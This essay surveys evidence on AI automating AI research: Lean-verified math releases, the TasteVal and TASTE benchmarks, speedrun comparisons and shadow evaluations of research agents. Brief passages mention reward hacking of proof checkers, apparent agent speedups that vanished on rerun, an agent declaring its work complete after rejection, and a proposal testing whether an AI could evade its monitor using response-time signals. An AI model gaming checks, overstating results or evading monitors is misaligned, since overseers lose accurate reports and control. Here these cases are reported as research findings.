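Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tried this with published work in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They showed a model pairs of research ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1, trained on about 6,000 pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, chose correctly 77% of the time on papers published after its training data ended. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64% and human experts scored 49%, which is no better than guessing. It also scored 64%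 on unpublished ideas.

We can convert these percentages into the ρ of the earlier calculation. If scores and quality are jointly normal, a grader ranks a random pair correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. An accuracy of 77% then corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75, and 64% to about 0.42. Choosing the best of 100 ideas would gain about 1.9 standard deviations at 77% accuracy and 1.1 at 64%. Even the smaller gain would be valuable to a laboratory that can try only a few ideas. But the conversion is rough, and it probably overstates ρ if the pairs included many easy comparisons.

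A model that trains on old results learns which ideas worked at the scale and in the problem areas people had already explored. Published papers leave out most failures, although a laboratory's private records would include them. The model also learns to predict a metric that somebody else chose. Judging an experiment without knowing the metric is harder, and the TasteVal benchmark tests this by hiding the metric.

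Models can also build their own ways to check their work. They can write tests for software, and they can translate a mathematical proof they have found into a form that a program can check. This approach has gone furthest in mathematics. In one case, making the answer checkable took far less time than finding it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

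### What a proof checker can do

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A proof checker is a nearly ideal grader because it is fast and cheap, a laboratory can run it as often as it likes, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the argument convincing.

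AI's output in mathematics grew very quickly in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that they were hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI followed with a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May, ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and a Navier–Stokes result in September. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of problems. OpenAI chose what to release each time, so the numbers exaggerate or understate the trend to an unknown degree. Still, rapid progress in mathematics fits the slower scenario, in which AI research is limited by what can be checked.

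The October manuscripts came from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians, which did not endorse the findings.

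Nearly two months later, experts had checked only part of the release:

- Between 40% and 45% of the results came with Lean code, depending on who counts and how. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, notes that nobody had yet systematically carried out the tests needed to rely on that code.

- For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of Buzzard's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

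- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces them to a sign error in one, on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others, as Mint reports.

- Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that his main concern is the more than half without Lean verification.

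Experts had not read all 722 manuscripts closely, so the fact that only three were withdrawn doesn't establish a low error rate. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often it succeeds or which kinds of problem it tends to fail on.

A later result shows how much faster checking goes when everything it requires is already in place. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

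Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several kernels also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The kernels checked an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

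These precautions are necessary because Lean, like any other grader, can have loopholes. Xena Project mentions a recent bug that affected Lean's soundness (its guarantee never to accept a false proof) and the worry that AI will reward hack. Experts in mathematics could address both concerns with more software, an option few other fields have.

### What a proof checker cannot do

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

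The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, is more serious. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, which is half of another famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University calls the claim extremely misleading. The official description of the problem excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI established, unless the proof also establishes certain other properties. If he is right, the Lean code could be free of errors and still not prove what OpenAI says it does. He adds in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the physicists who assessed the work mainly checked whether the code matched the written claims.

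The manuscripts also suggest that skill at proving theorems does little to improve writing. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them had a stranger sent them. Another mathematician's colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was more positive and thought the papers he looked at did better at citing other people's work. These are only a few reactions to a very large release. Still, the model proved theorems that experts could not and often failed to explain them, even though it must have been trained on a great deal of clear mathematical writing. This is some evidence against the view that skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest of a job.

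It is less clear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them itself, because they were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can supply some of its own practice problems, at least where it can check the answers. That would weaken Reed's claim that only the outside world provides them. Mathematicians will need time to decide whether the questions were worth asking.

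One of OpenAI's late-November claims could affect AI research directly, because it concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training a language model. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI says it has determined exactly how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow as they get larger. OpenAI has formalized the main claim in Lean, but a method that is faster for sufficiently large matrices may be slower at the sizes laboratories use. An engineer could find out by writing the kernel and timing it. A laboratory couldn't use a test like that to decide which of its many untested ideas for training a better model deserves the next large run.

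## Can research taste be measured, and are models acquiring it?

Deciding which untested idea deserves the next large run takes research taste. Until recently, forecasters mostly had to guess how quickly AI would acquire it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) replaced part of this guesswork with a measurement.

Their benchmark, published in October, measures experimental taste, the part of research taste used to design and interpret experiments once the problem is given. It doesn't test whether a model can find problems worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn also count as taste.

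### Separating taste from coding

On most benchmarks of AI research, an agent can do badly because it chose poor experiments or because its code had bugs. TasteVal separates these causes by dividing the work between two agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words to the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Coder writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them, and the Researcher decides what to try next. To keep the roles separate, other models reject experiment descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, as well as reports that suggest what to do next.

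The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing pre-training data, fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that future models can't train on the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how well the tasks represent real research. They published the instructions for one unused task. In it, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and selects 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's average loss across the nine languages, weighted equally, but the pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, which pages to throw away, and which experiments would inform those decisions.

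Each run gets 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 GPU and can last at most 120 hours in total. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and has no separate limit on thinking time. It receives a validation score for each submission, but its final result comes from a hidden test set. Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models from 2023 to 2026, with six runs per model on each task.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

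### The compute multiplier

Suppose the expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours of computation, and a model reaches it after 20. The model needed half the experiment compute, so its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model is weaker than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model took 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

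TasteVal also compares final scores, regardless of how quickly each side reached them. A deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1. A model that goes on to score 1.5 by the end of its 40 hours still has a compute multiplier of 2.

The compute multiplier is the more useful number for growth models, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling experiment compute. But all the computing in TasteVal happens in sequence, so a multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same GPU. A researcher with half as many GPUs and the same amount of time might not get that result. A longer run lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, whereas more GPUs only allow more experiments in each round.

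| Model | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final score relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
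| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching the expert's level with less than half the compute. Several other models also scored above 1, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the GPU, compared with $9,123 for an expert run, which was mostly salary.

The baseline is the best of about three people who each worked on the problem for a few days. It is a fair standard for a competent specialist, but less useful for comparing models with the best researchers at a leading laboratory. A direct comparison with the expert can't show how far a model exceeds the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models, including Opus 5.5, with Opus 5.0 and convert the result. They trust the trend more than any single model's multiplier, because there are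 only eight tasks and multipliers often differ between them by orders of magnitude.

From 2023 to December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% CI 1.7–5.0), a pace that would make it 16 times larger in a year. The acceleration also appears with several other ways of fitting the data. Leaving out the two newest models weakens it somewhat, but the doubling time is still about three months.

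Final scores show no significant break. They doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% CI 8.4–29.8).

### How both trends can be true

The two results are compatible because scores rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly at the end. For example, an expert might score 0.2 after one hour, 0.4 after two, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that improves its final score from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles both its score and its compute multiplier, which rises from 1/40 to 2/40. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.9 raises its score by only an eighth, but its multiplier still doubles, from 10/40 to 20/40. Improving from 0.9 to 1.0 doubles the multiplier again.

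If final scores rise at a steady rate, the compute multiplier will rise slowly while models are weak and much faster once they approach expert level. The table fits this pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the multiplier rose fourfold. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.8, the final score rose only about 1.9-fold, but the multiplier rose sevenfold.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer for the newest models. Opus 5.5 has 2.3 times the expert's multiplier and a 14% higher final score. If that relationship between compute and score holds, each doubling of the multiplier raises the score by about 12%, so doubling the score takes a little over six doublings of the multiplier. At three months per doubling, that is about 19 months, well within the uncertainty around the measured 14.6 months.

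Jaffe and Sherburn also checked smaller budgets, which end each run before progress slows as much. The compute multiplier then doubles more slowly and final scores double faster (every 11.6 months with a 10-hour budget). We would expect this if the flattening of the curves explains much of the difference.

The break in December 2025 could therefore come partly or wholly from steady improvement that reached the flat part of the experts' curves, rather than from models suddenly learning research faster. The saving in compute is still real. A laboratory that has already found the easy gains is on a flat part of its own curve, where a slightly better researcher could save it many experiments. But the three-month doubling time depends on how flat the curves are, and the curves for a real research programme might be quite different.

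### Is it only optimizing a score?

Someone who expects the slower scenario can accept every result so far and still argue that TasteVal measures optimization more than taste. Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify, with a clear measure of progress and little noise in the scoring. Each task needs only one GPU, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. They say progress so far has relied on "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods.

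To see how much the models depended on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks with the metric hidden. The Researcher gets no validation set and no scores, and is told only that its submission will be scored. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions and would probably have done worse on them too, so the lower figures understate how the models compare with experts working without scores.

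Losing half the multiplier amounts to about three months of progress on the recent trend. The rate of improvement matters more for the dispute. If models were improving mainly when a score is available, the newer model should have had a smaller advantage over the older one with the metric hidden. Its multiplier was 8 times the older model's with the metric and about 9 times without it. This is mild evidence against the slower scenario, and it comes from only two models.

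In almost every run, the models built their own test set to stand in for the hidden one. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing what to measure is a research skill, and on this evidence the newer model is better at it. However, Jaffe and Sherburn took care not to make success depend on luck, so a sensible researcher could work out roughly what the hidden metric rewarded, and nobody can guarantee that for an open research question.

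They also looked for original ideas. A model sorted 540 of the final submissions into four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.

- *Composed* submissions combine known components in a new way.

- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one known component.

- *Invented* submissions contain at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

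None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs. None of the human submissions counted as invented either. By the same classification, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Without inventing anything, the experts set a baseline that most models couldn't reach, so these tasks probably don't reward invention within 40 GPU-hours. Models can match specialists without new ideas, but the result leaves open whether they can only recombine what people have already found or could produce new ideas when a problem requires them.

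Better submissions tended to involve more than tuning. Most runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while composed submissions were the largest group above 0.5. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* considers the extreme case, in which a researcher with enough taste infers the next design from experiments others have already done. To test prediction directly, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, each with the earlier experiments and scores from its run, and asked them to predict the experiment's score.

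Some error is unavoidable because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Repeating some of the experiments with different random starting values put this error at about 0.21, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between consecutive experiments. Guessing that a run's latest score won't change gives an error of 0.61. Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, and their error has been falling by about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. That is far slower than a doubling every three months suggests, and models still have to run most experiments to find out what happens.

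The transcripts also show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for noise. The strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much results vary between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Such bad habits do little harm when a task's score is fast to measure and varies little between runs, but on noisy experiments they could lead a laboratory to build on improvements that don't exist.

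More thinking seems to help. Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to write 200,000 tokens between experiments before it could idle, unless the current experiment finished first. Under this rule, it often wrote down numerical predictions and rules for abandoning an experiment. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high as at its usual maximum effort, though the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18. If the gain is real, a laboratory short of chips for experiments could get somewhat more out of them by letting its AI researchers think longer.

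### What the trend does to the forecasts

In the AI Futures Model, with the values Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, research taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2. Using 4.6 instead of 8 in the model raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of taste alone comes faster than the last, from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that it arrives before 2030 rises from 46% to 69%.

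We can roughly translate this into the growth law, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. On that assumption, m is about 0.56 if taste doubles every 8 points and about 1 if it doubles every 4.6 points. In the second case, progress accelerates whenever β is below 1.

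Jaffe and Sherburn call their substitution a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that taste on large, parallel experiments improves at the same rate as on a single GPU. It also assumes that models get better at choosing problems, which the benchmark doesn't measure, as quickly as they get better at designing experiments. If problem choice improves more slowly, the results are upper bounds.

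The measurement is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the new figure runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's value of about 8. Before December 2025, taste doubled only every 15.7 points, and using that rate would have moved the forecast in the other direction. If the flattening of the experts' curves caused the break, neither figure necessarily applies to frontier research. Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose forecasts depend on this quantity, also supported the design of the benchmark. Involving forecasters is a sensible way to get a measurement they can use, but researchers with other views should repeat it on their own tasks.

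The estimate could also be too low. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to improve the software around the models, and they spent about thirty times as much on each expert run as on each Opus 5.5 run. Laboratories may also not yet be training models for experimental taste. If so, taste has improved only as a by-product of general progress, and it could improve faster if laboratories trained for it.

TasteVal also changes Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of whether the loop sustains itself. The only benefit of more capable AI they counted was more research for each dollar a laboratory spends on running AI researchers. Better taste also makes each dollar spent on experiments more productive. At one doubling every 4.6 ECI points, each extra point adds about 15% to the value of experiment compute, which is almost exactly the threshold they calculated for research effort as a whole.

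This weakens an important reason for doubting the loop, that experiments take up most of the research budget. If better taste also makes experiments more valuable, how a laboratory divides its budget between experiments and AI researchers hardly matters. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the loop would then sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But this requires a fully automated laboratory, where AI directs every experiment. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under the more optimistic half of the assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

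### Judging ideas without a metric

To test the part of taste that TasteVal leaves out, a benchmark needs a way to decide which ideas are good before anyone has tried them. One approach is to take ideas from the past and look at how the field received them. In December 2025, Mahajan and colleagues built *TastyBench* from 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, all from early 2024. They ranked the papers by how quickly each gathered citations over 15 months, then showed models short descriptions of the ideas in two papers at a time and asked which paper was more promising.

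Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at this, and longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but without human scores for comparison, they couldn't say whether the models were worse than people. They also consider citations a flawed measure. A paper can be cited often because its authors are famous or its topic is fashionable, and this test left out every paper with fewer than 20 citations, including nearly all the failures that a researcher with good taste would have avoided.

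*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write their own proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then scored the proposals on how closely they resembled what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the six models matched the broad directions fairly well but concrete approaches much less well. Because the test rewards agreement with the field, a low score could mean either that the ideas were bad or that they were good but nobody had pursued them.

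For *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark separate from TasteVal, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers directly which proposals they preferred. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 AI safety research proposals. One would test whether an AI system could evade its monitor more easily after observing details such as response times. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then check each person's preferences against those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that person's discussion.

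| Judgments included | Agreement with researchers outside the discussion |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident only, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and discussion by itself didn't help. Agreement rose clearly only for judgments in which people were strongly confident after talking to a colleague. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs where a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The 77% figure is an estimate that combines scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

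Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Most other models did no better than chance. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could think for longer, which suggests that reasoning helps on this task, but the margin of error on each score is about ten percentage points.

The models struggled partly because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question Opus 4.6 had written it to answer, although their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got fewer than a third of the other 18 right. A laboratory could probably fix a bias like that with better training, so the gap to 77% may close quickly.

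Opus 5.0 needed slightly less compute than the best human experts on TasteVal, where it had a score to work towards, but on TASTE it was close to chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers would prefer. We would expect this pattern in the slower scenario. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the benchmarks also differ in subject and in how much the model can do. On TasteVal a model spends days running experiments and learning from them, while on TASTE it reads two proposals and gives an opinion.

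TASTE also gives people an advantage, because the researchers could discuss each proposal with a colleague and change their minds, while the models could not. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Before discussion, individual researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the results don't show that a researcher working alone has better judgment than Fable 5.

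### What the experts disagree about

The low agreement between experts limits how much a model could learn from them. By the conversion in the previous section, 53% agreement means that two researchers' scores have a correlation of about 0.09. If their scores correlate only because both reflect the proposals' quality, each researcher's scores have a correlation of about 0.3 with quality, similar to the poor grader's in the earlier calculation. Averaging ten researchers' scores would raise this to about 0.7 if their errors are independent. These estimates are rough, because the data are also consistent with no correlation at all.

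Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 37% of cases, more care or better information could have fixed the disagreement. Someone had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how well the proposal answered the question. A model that reads carefully and knows the literature should avoid most of these problems. It might therefore judge proposals more consistently than a tired expert without having any deeper insight.

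In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about factual questions, such as whether a technique would generalize. Carrying out the project would often show who was closer to the truth, so training a model on past outcomes could help. However, some of these disagreements are about how AI systems that don't exist yet will behave.

Another 21% of disagreements were about how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty. Experiments can't fully settle these, because two people can agree about everything a project would find and still disagree about whether it is worth doing. A laboratory can choose its own weights and train a model to apply them. The model would then have that laboratory's taste, and how well its work turned out could depend on whether those priorities were sound.

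Training on confident agreement avoids much of the noise but leaves out the hardest decisions. The final benchmark contains only pairs where a confident researcher thought one proposal was much better than the other. A laboratory choosing its next large run has usually discarded the obviously weak ideas already and must choose among several that its best researchers rate about equally. If a model's rating of one of these differed from theirs, they would have to run the experiment to find out whether the model's taste was better or worse than their own.

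## Can AI systems carry out open-ended research on their own?

TasteVal and TASTE test parts of a researcher's job. An agent working alone also has to manage its time and budget, notice when a line of work has failed, and decide when it has answered the research question. Agents already complete some kinds of research project from start to finish, and they do best on those where a program scores every attempt.

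### Speeding up code

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

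Anthropic calls this superhuman, which is fair if the comparison is with one day of a researcher's work. But the post gives no figure for what the researcher could do in a month, and code that a person can speed up fourfold in a day still has many easy improvements left.

Agents do much worse once people have already found the easy improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time. By March 2026 the record was about 85 seconds. In July, evaluators used the contest to compare the cost-effectiveness of agents and experts. They estimated, partly from interviews with two prolific contributors, that each further 1% speedup takes about $2,500 of human labour. They then started six agents from one of the March records to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agents.

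GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when the evaluators reran the final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but people were better value once spending passed a threshold of at most about $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, $3,000 would buy about one second off an 85-second run. The estimate of human costs is rough, and the comparison leaves out people working with agents, who might do better than either alone.

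Shetty's distinction between shallow, moderate and deep optimization helps to explain the contrast. Tuning is shallow and adapting a known method is moderate, while deep optimization needs theoretical insight, an idea from another field or a new architecture. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which Shetty wrote with Cunningham, gives a deep example from the speedrun. In November 2024 a contributor borrowed a pattern of connections from a 2015 computer-vision network and cut the training time by 8%, and later records built on the change. Developers of several optimization benchmarks report that agents find surface-level speedups but no new algorithms. (No model invented anything on TasteVal either, though neither did the experts.)

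If agents can't do deep optimization, each new model should bring a one-time jump. Agents would make the improvements they can, then stall until a better model arrives. On a very loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the jump in March 2026 was equal to about a month of professional effort per problem.

### Months of software, days of research

Greenblatt found a similar contrast when he gave agents much larger projects. In a spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, he describes two software projects that he thinks would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions and let the agents run with almost no help. In each project, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code quality was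 low.

He also gave the agents the AI research task of improving something that people had already optimized well. He tentatively estimates that their progress equaled between a few days and a little over a week of a strong professional's work. They were poor at finding good ideas, deciding which ones to investigate and judging how much time to give each. They spent most of their effort on small tweaks and a lot of time waiting for runs to finish.

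Both kinds of task had usable scores, so having a grader doesn't fully explain the difference. In the software projects, the agents could usually tell from a failed test what to fix next, so a bad decision did little harm. On the research task, they could tell from a disappointing score that an idea had failed, but not which idea to try instead.

Greenblatt sorts tasks into those an AI can check while it works, those only the laboratory can check when it trains the model, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He suspects that performance drops more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. If he is right, building a training environment for a research skill will help less than it did for coding, unless the model can also check its own results as it works.

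He estimated that agents could complete half of the software tasks that take people somewhere between a month and several years, if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. That was about 20 times longer than on METR's standard tasks, when he had expected it to be 4 times longer. A commenter objected that these projects are unusually easy to split up, so the relevant length might be only days or a week. However, METR reported in April 2026 that agents could complete some coding tasks in the MirrorCode benchmark that take people weeks. When the full benchmark came out in July, no AI system could solve its hardest tasks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*.

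The results led Greenblatt to raise his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. But he thinks AI's taste and judgment are improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent.

### Shadow evaluations

In all of these tasks, success was defined in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a metric. Agents worked on the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

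One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, whose accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that works without the correct answers for the new data and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly.

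Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit to run the model, separate credit for GPUs, and full web access. It could start other agents to help it. One of these helpers saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. The main agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm for tables |
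|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired crashed GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and both reviewers recognized them as similar to their own early ideas.

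### How the projects went wrong

Both agents gave up too early on their best ideas. The agent working on personality traits had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. After five hours, it had some basic positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The agent working on the alarm tested six approaches on small or artificial data and rejected all of them within 14 hours. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, rejecting ideas quickly left them with the weakest.

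The second agent had more than 100 hours left but never returned to the search. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't show that no attempt would succeed. The agent's own AI reviewer had made almost the same objection, that failure with six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove there is no advantage.

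The agents therefore received much of the criticism they needed. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the internal reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. They usually narrowed a claim or added a caveat when they should have redesigned the experiment, so the papers' claims became more accurate but no more interesting. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

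Both agents used less than half of their API credit. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents abandoned their initial claims, which would have been more appealing, when the evidence contradicted them.

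If AI reviewers can recognize bad research better than AI agents can avoid producing it, a laboratory could train the agents to get higher scores from the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't test it with two bad papers, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

### How much two cases can show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. This could have biased them toward lower scores, but it can hardly explain the page limits, the unspent credit or the artificial data. Several of the researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate uncontrollably. They disclose this and have released the reviews and much of the material from the runs.

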